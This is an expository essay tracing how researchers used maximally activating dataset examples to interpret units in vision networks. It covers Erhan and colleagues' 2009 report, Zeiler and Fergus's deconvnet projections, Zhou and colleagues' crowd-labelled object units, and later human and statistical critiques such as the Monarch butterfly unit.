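# The origins of maximally activating dataset examples in convolutional network visualization

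## Real images or synthetic ones: Erhan and colleagues, 2009

A maximally activating dataset example is a real input, usually a photograph, that makes one element of a trained neural network respond more strongly than almost any other input in a collection. To find out what the element detects, researchers run the whole collection through the network, keep the few images with the strongest response, and look for something those images share. If all of them show dogs' faces, researchers would guess that the element responds to dogs' faces. An alternative is to have a computer build an image from scratch to produce the strongest response. A technical report from Montreal compared the two methods in 2009.

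A neural network consists of layers of simple computing elements called units or neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and usually passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation for that input. In a convolutional network, which is designed for images, the weights form a small grid, or filter, that the network applies at every position of the image. Each filter thus produces a grid of activations, its feature map, and researchers usually count the filter and its map as a single unit. To rank images by such a unit, they have to reduce the map to one number, such as its largest value or its average. Each activation in the map depends on only part of the image, its receptive field, which grows from one layer to the next.

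First-layer weights are easy to interpret because they attach directly to pixels and can be displayed as a small image. They tend to resemble pen strokes when the network has learned from handwritten digits, and edges when it has learned from natural scenes. Weights in higher layers attach to the outputs of other units, with nonlinear functions in between, so they can't be displayed as an image in the same way.

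Neuroscientists had the same difficulty with living cells and dealt with it by showing animals different stimuli. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from single cells while they projected patterns of light onto a screen. One cell did not respond to round spots of any size. After trying many shapes, they found that a narrow horizontal slit of light would make it fire. Luck also played a part. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, recounts a 1958 session in which a cell that had been silent for hours "went off like a machine gun" as the two men slid a black dot into their instrument. Work on human patients is closer to searching a fixed collection. The review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes a neuron that fired to seven different pictures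 of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other celebrities, landmarks and animals. Researchers found it by screening many pictures for ones that set off a response.

### Two searches

Write h(x) for the activation of a chosen unit when the network receives the input x, and "arg max" for the input at which h is largest. The two methods differ only in where they look:

- top example = arg max h(x), over all x in a probing set D
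- synthetic optimum = arg max h(x), over all x with norm ‖x‖ = ρ

The probing set is the fixed collection of real inputs, and "top example" is short for a maximally activating dataset example. The norm of an image is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, a measure of the image's overall strength.

A linear unit with two input pixels and weights (3, 4) computes h(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Suppose inputs must have norm 1 and the probing set contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The first scores 3, the second scores 4, and the third scores 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8, which makes it the top example. But the highest-scoring input of norm 1 points in the same direction as the weights. Dividing (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives this input, (0.6, 0.8), which scores 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.

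The scores are close, but the top example is misleading. Its first pixel is brighter, which suggests that the first pixel counts for more, although the second has the larger weight. The collection held nothing better. The synthetic optimum has the right proportions because, for a linear unit, it is a scaled copy of the weights. Without a limit on the norm there would be no maximum, since doubling an input doubles this unit's activation. Real photographs differ in norm. If (2, 0) were added to the collection, it would rank first with a score of 6 only because it is brighter.

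The definition with a fixed norm is older than 2009. In *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, Berkes and Wiskott (2005) characterized each unit of a model of the visual cortex by its "optimal excitatory stimulus", the input that produced the largest response among those whose norm equalled the average norm of the training inputs. They compared this to the way physiologists describe a neuron by whatever excites it most. They could calculate the optimal stimulus exactly because their units were quadratic functions of the input, but no such calculation is available for a unit several layers deep in a network.

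### The Montreal report

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues wanted a visualization method that would work on any layer of nearly any network. New ways of training deep networks had appeared in 2006, but researchers compared the results by their error rates and had little idea of what the upper layers had learned. Erhan and colleagues started from the idea that a pattern to which a unit responds maximally may be a good first approximation of what the unit does. The obvious way to find such a pattern is to search the training or test set for the inputs that activate the unit most.

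Erhan and colleagues saw three problems with this. A researcher has to decide how many inputs to keep for each unit, and the method gives no way to choose the number. The inputs then have to be combined somehow to find what they have in common. And perhaps only part of each input contributes to the activation, which is hard to tell by inspection. They cover these problems in a single paragraph. In the next, they write that they had "restricted [themselves] needlessly" to real inputs, and turn to searching over all inputs of fixed norm, which they named activation maximization. The paper does not return to real inputs. Its experiments compare activation maximization with two other techniques, and none of its figures shows a top example.

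The networks were not convolutional either. One was a deep belief net, with three stacked layers that each learn a probabilistic model of the output of the layer below. The other was a stacked denoising autoencoder, whose layers each learn to restore a deliberately corrupted input. In both, every unit of the first layer receives every pixel, so there are no feature maps and no small receptive fields. The report mentions convolutional networks only as a hope for later work. It is an unusual precursor to top examples in convolutional networks, because it studies other kinds of network and describes the method mainly to explain why the researchers preferred another.

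In their own procedure, Erhan and colleagues started from an image of random pixel values. They computed the gradient of the unit's activation (its summed input before the nonlinear function) with respect to the pixels, which is how much the activation would rise for a small increase in each pixel. They then moved the image a step in that direction and rescaled it so that its norm equaled the average norm in the dataset. They repeated these steps until the activation hardly grew. The procedure did not limit pixels to the range of real images, and when the team tried such a limit on the digits, the results got worse.

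They applied this to units in the second and third layers, using 2.5 million distorted versions of the MNIST handwritten digits, at 28×28 pixels, and 100,000 patches of natural images, at 12×12. For each unit they ran the ascent from nine random starts. Most runs reached roughly the same pattern, with nearly equal activations, which surprised the team because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function with no obvious reason to have a single peak. Some of the patterns for digits looked like pseudo-digits, while those for natural patches included gratings and corners. As a check, they fed each unit's optimal pattern to the other units and found that the patterns were mostly specific to their own units.

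The agreement between the nine starts is important to the case against real inputs, because if a unit has one peak, the method returns one picture, with nothing to count or combine. When the team moved to natural patches of 20×20 pixels, the ascent no longer converged to a single pattern. They had suggested that in such cases one can average the patterns, keep the one with the highest activation, or display them all. A researcher with a set of top examples faces the same choices, so the method has less of an advantage on larger images. The team suspected that it had worked because digits and tiny patches are simple, and they thought convolutional designs might make it work on larger images.

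Agreement between runs from different starting images is also weaker evidence than it seems. In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) observe that such runs often produce similar images even though a unit can respond strongly to several distinct kinds of thing. One face-detecting unit, for example, responded to the faces of lions as well as people. They add that on networks for photographs, plain gradient ascent tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but is unrecognizable to people. Later researchers therefore added constraints that favour smooth or natural-looking images, which improved the pictures but made them depend partly on the constraint.

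Nguyen and colleagues still prefer synthesis. They repeat the objection that a real image doesn't show which part of it activates the unit. If a photograph shows a bird on a branch, for example, the unit could be responding to the bird or the branch. They also add two objections that are not in the 2009 report. Testing every unit on a large collection of images is laborious, and the collection may not contain the most informative images, as in the two-pixel example.

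### A face unit, shown both ways

Other researchers used both real and synthetic images. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained a nine-layer autoencoder with a billion connections on 10 million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos. They then asked whether any unit had learned to detect faces. This network was not convolutional either, because although each unit was connected to only a small region of the layer below, units at different positions did not share weights.

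The test set held 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces and the rest were objects drawn at random from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every unit, the team tried 20 activation thresholds and recorded the best accuracy at distinguishing faces from other images. The best unit reached 81.7%. Always answering "no face" would score 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple linear filters scored 74%. When the team removed images with detectable faces from the training data and retrained the network, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%.

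To confirm that this unit's ideal stimulus was a face, Le and colleagues displayed the 48 test images that activated it most and, below them, an image optimized to activate it, with its norm held fixed. They noted that the strongest responses in a test set may partly reflect noise, and that optimization can get stuck at a local optimum. They considered the two methods complementary and took both results as confirmation that the unit had learned the concept of a face.

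The real images deserve less weight than the synthetic one. Faces made up 35% of the probing set, so 48 images picked at random would include about 17 of them. In the training frames, a standard face detector found faces in fewer than 3% of sampled patches. The team had also picked the unit because it separated faces from other things on these same images, so the top 48 partly repeat that selection. A unit that responded to any round, skin-coloured shape might produce much the same top 48 in a collection with so many faces and few other objects of that shape and colour. The optimized image does not depend on what the test set contains. The top 48 are also only about 0.13% of the collection, and at 81.7% accuracy the unit misclassifies some 6,800 images.

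### Asking people

For a decade, researchers argued from what looked convincing to them. Erhan and colleagues had said that they had no objective measure for comparing their methods. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) introduced one in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They measured how well people could predict a unit's behaviour after seeing real or synthetic images.

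They used Inception V1, a convolutional network for classifying photographs, and measured each unit's activation by the average of its feature map. A participant saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. These were either all natural or all synthetic, and the synthetic ones came from a much-refined form of activation maximization published in 2017. The participant had to choose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, activated the unit strongly. Ten participants who knew convolutional networks chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic images and 92 ± 2% with natural images, which the team had intended only as a baseline. Guessing would give 50%. Participants were also more confident with natural images, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

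A further experiment with 23 people, both experts and lay participants, bears on the old worry about how many examples to keep and how to combine them. With one strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% for natural images and 64% for synthetic ones. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, it was 91% for natural images and 72% for synthetic ones. People evidently combine real examples quite well by eye, and gain more from extra real examples than from extra synthetic images. Experts did no better than lay participants.

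The natural images may have had an advantage, because the test photographs came from the same extreme end of the same collection. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to cover natural inputs anyway. That is a fair point about the purpose of explanations, but participants may still have matched photographs by general resemblance without understanding what the unit detects.

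The same group's next experiment removes most of that doubt, and in it natural images lose their lead. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place, and asked which copy activated the unit more. General resemblance is little help when both pictures are the same photograph. The task tests the complaint that real examples do not reveal which part of the image matters, and it ought to favour synthetic images, whose advocates say they isolate the cause. Participants chose correctly about 67% of the time with synthetic images and 66 to 67% with the alternatives, which included natural images and natural images blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. With no reference images,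 they scored 60%. The complaint about real examples is therefore sound, but it applies about equally to synthetic images.

The original result held up on other networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine networks. People did better with natural images than with synthetic ones in every network, and their accuracy with natural images was around 80%. For two of the networks, the researchers kept the same reference images but made the test slightly harder by drawing the new photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very extreme. In a collection of a million images, some 10,000 lie above that mark. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and came close to chance with synthetic ones. People could recognize another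 of a unit's very strongest images much better than they could recognize a merely strong one, which is a more serious limit on top examples than anything in the 2009 report.

It is less clear why natural images do better than synthetic ones. One possible explanation comes from *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), which found that synthetic images made for units in the last layer of Inception V1 are processed along very different paths from natural images through most of the network. A synthetic image could then activate the right unit for reasons that seldom apply to photographs. Experiments with people are also expensive, and testing every unit of a single older network would cost around $25,000 by the 2023 estimate. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) has since introduced an automatic score that correlates well with the human results.

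Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) still make the old case against real images in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. They object that searching a dataset gives limited coverage and scales poorly, and that pooling several strong examples does not guarantee a coherent summary of the unit. They also repeat the 2009 remark about a needless restriction nearly word for word. The experiments with nine images are evidence against the objection to pooling, but they don't answer the one about coverage. Borowski and colleagues drew their test photographs from the same collection as their natural references, so the test could not show what the collection lacks.

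## Nine strongest activations per feature map: Zeiler and Fergus, 2014

Four years after Erhan and colleagues set real images aside, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), at New York University, returned to them to study convolutional networks. In 2012, a convolutional network built by Krizhevsky and colleagues had won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Its top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right class was not among its five best guesses, was 16.4%, against about 26% for the runner-up. Few people could explain why it did so well. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus argued that without an explanation, building better networks came down to trial and error. They wanted to see what the intermediate layers responded to and use that to improve the classifier. A revised version of the paper appeared at a conference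 in 2014.

Zeiler and Fergus had two complaints about activation maximization. It needs a carefully chosen starting image, and it gives no information about a unit's invariances, the changes to an input that leave the activation about as strong. For example, one synthetic picture of a dog's face doesn't show whether the unit would respond equally well to a dog in profile. Earlier researchers had tried to fix this by using a quadratic approximation to calculate how the activation falls off around the optimal image, but Zeiler and Fergus thought the invariances of higher layers were far too complex for that. They proposed collecting real images that strongly activate a unit and looking at how the images differ.

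### From an activation back to pixels

Their network had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. After each convolution, a rectifier replaces negative values with zero. Some layers then apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a feature map. The team trained the network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and used the 50,000 validation images as the probing set.

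For each feature map they displayed, Zeiler and Fergus took the nine strongest activations across the validation set. Each activation belongs to one position in the map and corresponds to the patch of a photograph inside its receptive field. A layer-5 map has 13×13 positions, so the nine shown were selected from about 8.4 million activations.

They then traced each of the nine back to the pixels with a deconvnet, a network that runs the convolutional network's operations in reverse:

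1. Run the photograph through the network. At each max-pooling layer, record which position in each neighbourhood held the largest value. These records are called switches.
2. In the layer under study, set every activation to zero except the chosen one.
3. Unpool, where the layer has pooling: put each value back at the position its switch recorded, and put zeros elsewhere.
4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero.
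5. Filter with the transposed weights: multiply a copy of the map's filter by each value, and add the copies together in the layer below, at the positions from which the filter had read.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the pixels are reached.

If a pooling neighbourhood holds the values 1, 5, 0 and 2, only the 5 goes up to the next layer. On the way down, the arriving value goes to the second position, and the other three positions get zero. The final projection looks like a fragment of the original photograph in which some structures stand out, supposedly those that contributed most to the activation. Zeiler and Fergus printed each projection alongside its image patch.

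### What the nine have in common, and how they differ

Erhan and colleagues had objected that a researcher with several top examples must somehow combine them. Zeiler and Fergus kept them separate because they wanted to see the differences. If nine patches show dogs' faces of various breeds and at various angles, the map evidently still responds when breed and angle change. A single example would hide this, and it can also change abruptly during training. When Zeiler and Fergus followed each map's strongest activation through training, the picture sometimes changed suddenly because a different photograph now produced that activation. They don't explain why they chose nine examples, so the first of the 2009 objections, about how many to keep, remained unanswered.

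The displays suggested a progression through the layers. Maps in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Maps in layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh, and to text. Those in layer 4 responded to features more specific to the classes the network had to recognize, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. In layer 5 the patches showed whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses.

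The figure shows a random subset of the feature maps in each layer, which is a strength because readers can judge how coherent an ordinary map looks. Le and colleagues had instead displayed the unit that scored best in a whole network. But Zeiler and Fergus wrote the descriptions themselves, chose which maps to describe, and didn't count how many maps had a recognizable theme.

One layer-5 map shows why Zeiler and Fergus wanted projections as well as patches. Its nine patches seem to have little in common because their foreground objects differ. In the projections, the objects fade and the grass behind them stands out, so the two concluded that the map responds to grass. Someone with only the patches might have called the map uninterpretable or named it after an object that appeared twice. Zeiler and Fergus also used the projections to distinguish their method from that of Girshick and colleagues,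 who displayed strongly activating patches as plain crops.

### Covering parts of the image

To check the projections, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph. At each position they recorded the total activity of the layer-5 feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region visible in the projection. They took this as validation of their other projections too.

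Three photographs are limited evidence for that conclusion. The test also confirms where the important region is better than it confirms what the projection shows there. A square over a dog's face hides the eyes, nose, fur and outline together, so the drop in activation can't confirm that the projection emphasizes the right ones. A plain crop would have pointed to roughly the same area.

The three photographs better show the difference between what activates a map and what the classifier relies on, because the team also recorded the probability of the correct class. In a picture of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face reduced both the map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian", and if the ball in the picture was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". In a picture labelled "car wheel", the strongest map responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive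 to the wheel. In the third, the strongest map responded to faces, while the classifier depended on an Afghan hound. So in two of the three cases, knowing what the strongest map responded to would not have explained the network's prediction.

### A better classifier

Zeiler and Fergus also used visualizations to find two faults in Krizhevsky's network. The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and projections from the second layer showed aliasing, the false patterns that arise when a grid samples an image too sparsely. They reduced the first-layer filters from 11×11 pixels to 7×7 and the stride, the distance between filter positions, from 4 pixels to 2. Their copy of Krizhevsky's network had a top-5 error of 18.1% on the validation set, and the new network had 16.5%, or about 800 fewer mistakes in 50,000 images.

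Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) based one of the three networks in *Return of the Devil in the Details* on this design and described its smaller filters and stride as beneficial, so the visualizations had evidently led to a useful idea.

But the gain is poor evidence that anyone can interpret the higher units correctly. Both faults were in the first two layers, and researchers can display first-layer filters directly, without top examples or a deconvnet. The change made no use of the dog-face and grass maps, so it would have worked just as well if researchers had misread them.

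It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the two repairs, because the new network differed in other ways and Zeiler and Fergus did not test these changes one at a time. Its second layer had a stride of 2, which Chatfield and colleagues explain, for their version, as a way to keep computing time reasonable. It also had full connections in layers 3 to 5, where Krizhevsky's network had left some out to split the work between two graphics processors.

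Finer sampling may improve accuracy whether or not aliasing was the problem. Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, found that shrinking the input images from 224 to 128 pixels a side lowered the accuracy of three well-known networks by about six percentage points. The comparison is loose, since Zeiler and Fergus kept the image size fixed and changed only how densely the first layer sampled the image. They also lowered the error to 16.0% by adding more maps to layers 3 to 5, a change for which they cite no visualization.

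### How much of a projection comes from the photograph

Critics soon turned to the deconvnet itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, showed that it nearly computes the gradient of the chosen activation with respect to the pixels, the same quantity that Erhan and colleagues had used to improve their synthetic images. Unpooling with switches and filtering with transposed weights are exactly what the standard algorithm for gradients, backpropagation, does at those layers. The difference is at the rectifier. Write x for the value that entered the rectifier on the way up, and r for the value that reaches it on the way down:

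- gradient: pass on r where x > 0, and zero elsewhere
- deconvnet: pass on r where r > 0, and zero elsewhere

Suppose the inputs to a rectifier at three positions were x = (2, −1, 3), and the values r = (−4, 5, 6) arrive from the layer above. The gradient rule passes on (−4, 0, 6), and the deconvnet rule passes on (0, 5, 6). The deconvnet discards the −4, which corresponds to an input that works against the activation. It keeps the 5, although the rectifier was off at that position, so a small change there would not have affected the activation.

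Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge the similarity in the 2014 version of the paper. They report in a footnote that they also tried the gradient's rule and found the results "significantly less clear". Clarity is a doubtful reason to prefer a rule, because a clear picture can still misrepresent the unit. The gradient at least measures something definite, the activation's sensitivity to each pixel.

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) points out that the photograph shapes the projection almost entirely through the switches, since the deconvnet's rule ignores x. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) applied the deconvnet to a network without max pooling, and therefore without switches. It still produced usable pictures for the first three layers, but no sharp, recognizable structure for higher layers. They suggested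 that higher units respond to too many different patterns for one picture to represent them, so a reasonable picture has to be conditioned on a particular photograph. In their view, a projection made with switches does not directly show what a unit has learned. They proposed guided backpropagation, which passes on r only where both x and r are positive (in the example, only the 6), and applied it to the top ten patches for each filter.

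If the photograph supplies most of the structure, the choice of starting unit may hardly matter. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on Krizhevsky's network in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016). They kept the switches from one photograph and projected down from the most active unit, then from a randomly chosen unit, and then from a random mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed, particularly those from deeper layers. This is the most serious evidence against the projections, although they showed only a few photographs. Their deconvnet pictures were also less sharp than Zeiler and Fergus's, and they could not obtain the modified network to find out why.

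Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained how a picture can look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. Random filters that respond positively to an image patch each resemble it slightly and are otherwise random. Averaging many of them cancels the random parts and leaves a copy of the patch. A deconvnet does something similar, because max pooling mostly selects positive responses and the backward rectifier makes the filters add up with positive weights. With the plain gradient, the weights have both signs, so the copies cancel and leave noise.

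Experiments by Nie and colleagues supported this. A deconvnet produced a recognizable picture of a tabby cat from a network with random weights. With a trained network, it recovered only part of the image because the filters block some of it, but the picture stayed nearly the same whichever class output they started from. They concluded that such pictures are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. However, they started from class outputs, and their argument for trained networks depends on the fully connected layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiment included units from the last pooling layer, so it is closer to the original displays.

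It is hard to tell from the projections whether the grass map responds to grass. If the projections only recovered the photographs, the foreground objects should have remained visible too. But grass is a dense texture full of edges, which might survive projection from many different units. Measuring the map's activation with the grass covered in each patch, and again with the foreground covered, could answer the question, but Zeiler and Fergus report no such test for this map.

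### Keeping the patches

These criticisms do not apply to the patches, because ranking real images requires only the activations. It needs no rule for running a rectifier backwards, and it works on networks without pooling. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that the image found by the search is already representative of the unit before the deconvnet is applied, which is a good reason to keep the patches even if one distrusts the projections.

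Projections were still in use in 2015, when Yosinski, Clune and colleagues released a tool with *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* that displays nine synthetic images, nine top patches and nine projections for a chosen map. By 2020, Borowski and colleagues were showing people natural images without projections. In their next experiment, the group used blurring to point out the important part of each image, which did not clearly help people. But the blurring did not come from a deconvnet, and a reader who sees only patches still cannot tell that the map is responding to the grass.

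Projections of the top nine images can't show what those images omit. With their tool, Yosinski and colleagues found a layer-5 map that responded most strongly to dogs' faces but also responded to flowers on a blanket. Neither its top nine images nor their projections contained flowers, though the synthetic images partly showed the response.

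## Naming units from their top sixty images: Zhou and colleagues, 2015

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, presented at a conference in 2015, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) at MIT wanted to know what a convolutional network learns when its training labels name only scenes, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery", and never the objects in them. Zeiler and Fergus had described their feature maps themselves the year before, using nine top examples for each. The MIT researchers paid strangers to describe each unit from its top sixty examples, then counted how many of the sixty fitted the description.

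Zhou and colleagues chose scenes because the parts of a scene are fairly clear. People divide a face into eyes, nose and mouth, but a network could divide it differently and recognize it just as well. A bedroom contains a bed, a lamp and walls, and these can be almost anywhere in the picture. If a scene network had units for beds and lamps, people could recognize them. The network could instead have learned textures or overall layouts.

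The team compared two networks that both used Krizhevsky's architecture. Places-CNN was trained on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, and ImageNet-CNN on 1.3 million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Differences between their units should therefore come mainly from the training data.

A first experiment tested whether objects mattered to Places-CNN's decisions. The team took scenes in which annotators had outlined every object and removed objects one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal least reduced the correct scene's score, until the network misclassified the scene. In bedrooms, the bed remained at the end in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. So the classifier depended on the parts of the image that contained certain objects, but a network could do that without having a separate unit for any of them.

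### Locating the part that matters

To study single units, Zhou and colleagues searched a probing set of about 200,000 images. Roughly half were object photographs from ImageNet's test set, and half were scenes from the SUN dataset. They ran both networks on the same mixture, which makes the comparison fairer than if they had tested each network only on the kind of image it was trained on.

For each unit, they took the images with the highest activations and looked for the part of each image responsible. They used a covering test like Zeiler and Fergus's instead of a deconvnet, moving an 11×11-pixel patch 3 pixels at a time, which took about 5,000 copies of each image. The changes in the unit's activation make up a discrepancy map, which has high values where covering the image made a large difference. Because the strongest response occurs at a different place in each image, they centred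 each map on that place before averaging them. The region of high values in the average is the unit's empirical receptive field.

It turned out to be much smaller than the theoretical receptive field, which follows from the network's wiring alone. These are the average side lengths in pixels:

| Layer | Theoretical | Places-CNN | ImageNet-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
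| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

Pool5 is the output of the fifth convolutional layer after max pooling, and has 256 units. A square 72 pixels on a side has about 14% of the area of one 195 pixels on a side. The smaller area partly addresses the objection from 2009 that a real image doesn't show which part of it activates the unit. The exact sizes depend on the method. If a unit responds to several cues at once, hiding one under a small patch may barely change the activation, and the region will look smaller than it is.

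### Sixty images and a name

The team used the feature maps and receptive fields to cut out the part of each image that activated the unit. They then showed the top 60 cut-outs for each unit to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A worker had to

1. name the theme that the images shared, in any words;
2. mark the images that did not fit it;
3. assign the theme to one of six levels: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes.

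Each set also contained three planted images with strongly negative scores for the unit. Workers could not submit their answers until they had marked these as misfits, which guarded against careless clicking.

A unit's precision is the share of its top images that the worker accepted as fitting the name. Georgia Tech's lecture slides about the paper, *What's going on inside deep networks?*, show pool5 units named "lamps" (84% precision), "legs" (96%) and "pool table" (70%). When counting units at each of the six levels, Zhou and colleagues used only those with a precision above 75%, which were around 60% of the units in each layer.

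This improved on the researchers' own descriptions because it produced a number for every unit, including the incoherent ones. But the person who judged the fit had also chosen the name, and a broader name fits more images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with a unit that responds only to pets. If its top images are a dog, a cat and another dog, "pet" fits all of them, but so does "animal". Precision on top images doesn't show whether a name is too broad, because the bears and flamingos that would count against "animal" are not among those images.

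Workers also make mistakes when judging whether an image contains a named concept. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% on this task in a later Mechanical Turk study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025). At that rate, a unit whose 60 images all fitted its name would score about 87% on average. Such errors could easily have put some units near the 75% cut-off on the wrong side of it.

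### Object units in a scene network

In both networks, early layers had more units for simple elements and colours, and later layers had more for objects and scenes. The networks differed most in the later layers, where Places-CNN had more object units, although its training data had no object labels, and ImageNet-CNN had more units for object parts. This comparison is the paper's main evidence that object detectors "emerge" from learning to classify scenes. Weaknesses in the labelling task affect the comparison less than they affect the individual names, because both networks' units were labelled in the same way.

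Several pool5 units in Places-CNN often detected the same object; fifteen responded to buildings, for example. Zhou and colleagues also report that 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects, which leaves 141 that did. They thought the 115 might reflect incomplete learning or a complementary code of textures and parts. The Georgia Tech slides give 151 object units, against 59 in ImageNet-CNN, so the count evidently depends on how one sorts the names. The boundary of "object" is also loose, since the paper's examples of object classes that pool5 units found include roads, which the workers' instructions had listed under surfaces.

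The network may learn to detect these objects because they are common or because they help tell scenes apart. Across object classes, the number of pool5 units for an object had a correlation of 0.54 with the object's frequency in SUN. The team also used SUN's annotations to find the single most informative object for each kind of scene, and counted how often each object came first. That count had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of units, which supports the second explanation, since common objects such as walls may do little to identify a room. However, a few objects with many units, such as buildings, could have a large influence on both correlations.

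The team then tested the names on images other than the top sixty, using 8,220 fully annotated SUN images of the same 205 kinds of scene, with no duplicates from Places-CNN's training collection. They treated the regions where a "bed" unit was active as guesses about where the beds were, and compared them with the annotators' outlines. Average precision summarizes the result over all activation thresholds, from strict ones that find few beds to lenient ones that find nearly all. It was 81.1% for beds, 47.6% for mountains, 47.2% for buildings, 36.2% for sofas, 22.9% for fireplaces and 12.7% for wardrobes. Zhou and colleagues called the performance of many units very high and saw it as strong evidence that they detect those objects, though the evidence for wardrobes is weak.

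### The butterfly unit

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argued that passing the 75% cut-off does not justify calling a unit a detector. They ran ImageNet's training photographs through AlexNet (Krizhevsky's network) and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They used ImageNet's class labels instead of asking people for names. A unit's precision was the largest share of its top 60 images that belonged to one class.

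Their main example is unit 1199 in fc6, the first fully connected layer. Of its top 60 images, 59 show Monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98. By Zhou and colleagues' criterion it is a Monarch detector. But the collection contains 1,241 Monarchs:

| | Monarchs | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| In the unit's top 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Not in its top 60 | 1,182 | 720,294 |

Recall is the share of all images of a concept on which the unit's activation exceeds a chosen threshold. With the threshold set just below the top 60, it is 59 out of 1,241, or about 0.05. Both figures are correct because they divide the same 59 images by different totals. Precision divides them by the 60 images on display, and recall by all the Monarchs there are. (Oikarinen and colleagues, in their paper on evaluating explanations, swap the two terms. They treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activation, so what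 Zhou and colleagues call precision is "recall" to them.)

The low recall is only weak evidence against unit 1199 being a Monarch detector. Sixty images can include at most 60 of the 1,241 Monarchs, so even a perfect detector would have a recall of about 0.05 at this threshold. The unit differs from a perfect detector only at lower thresholds. A perfect detector would respond more strongly to all 1,241 Monarchs than to any other image, but unit 1199 has an activation of exactly zero for 72 of them, while more than 120,000 other images activate it to some degree. The top 60 would look almost the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the unit is a detector.

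The 72 Monarchs also show that AlexNet can identify a Monarch without this unit. Gale and colleagues had kept only images that the network classified correctly, so it recognized those butterflies while the unit was silent.

Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that best separated Monarchs from everything else. About 99% of the images above it were not Monarchs. But only one image in 581 is a Monarch, so even if a unit responded to every Monarch and just 1% of the other images, 85% of the images that activated it would show something else. Unit 1199 was inactive for about 83% of the whole collection but only 6% of the Monarchs, so its activity is clearly related to them. Gale and colleagues suggest that it responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes, which is a more accurate but less useful description than "Monarch detector".

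Other units did little better. For each unit, Gale and colleagues measured the share of its best class's images that ranked above the first image of any other class. The highest share was 8%, for another unit that preferred Monarchs.

They concede that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the unit should respond to most images of the object (recall above 0.5), and most of the images it responds to should show the object (precision above 0.5). In their view, no hidden unit they examined in AlexNet deserved the name.

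### What the butterfly leaves open

The 2015 result for beds appears to meet this standard. Average precision is roughly precision averaged over every level of recall from 0 to 1. If precision never exceeded 0.5 once recall had passed 0.5, the average could be at most 0.75, with a precision of 1 over the first half and 0.5 over the second. Beds scored 0.81, which is above that limit. The other objects' lower scores don't guarantee that they meet the standard, so most of the names remain in doubt.

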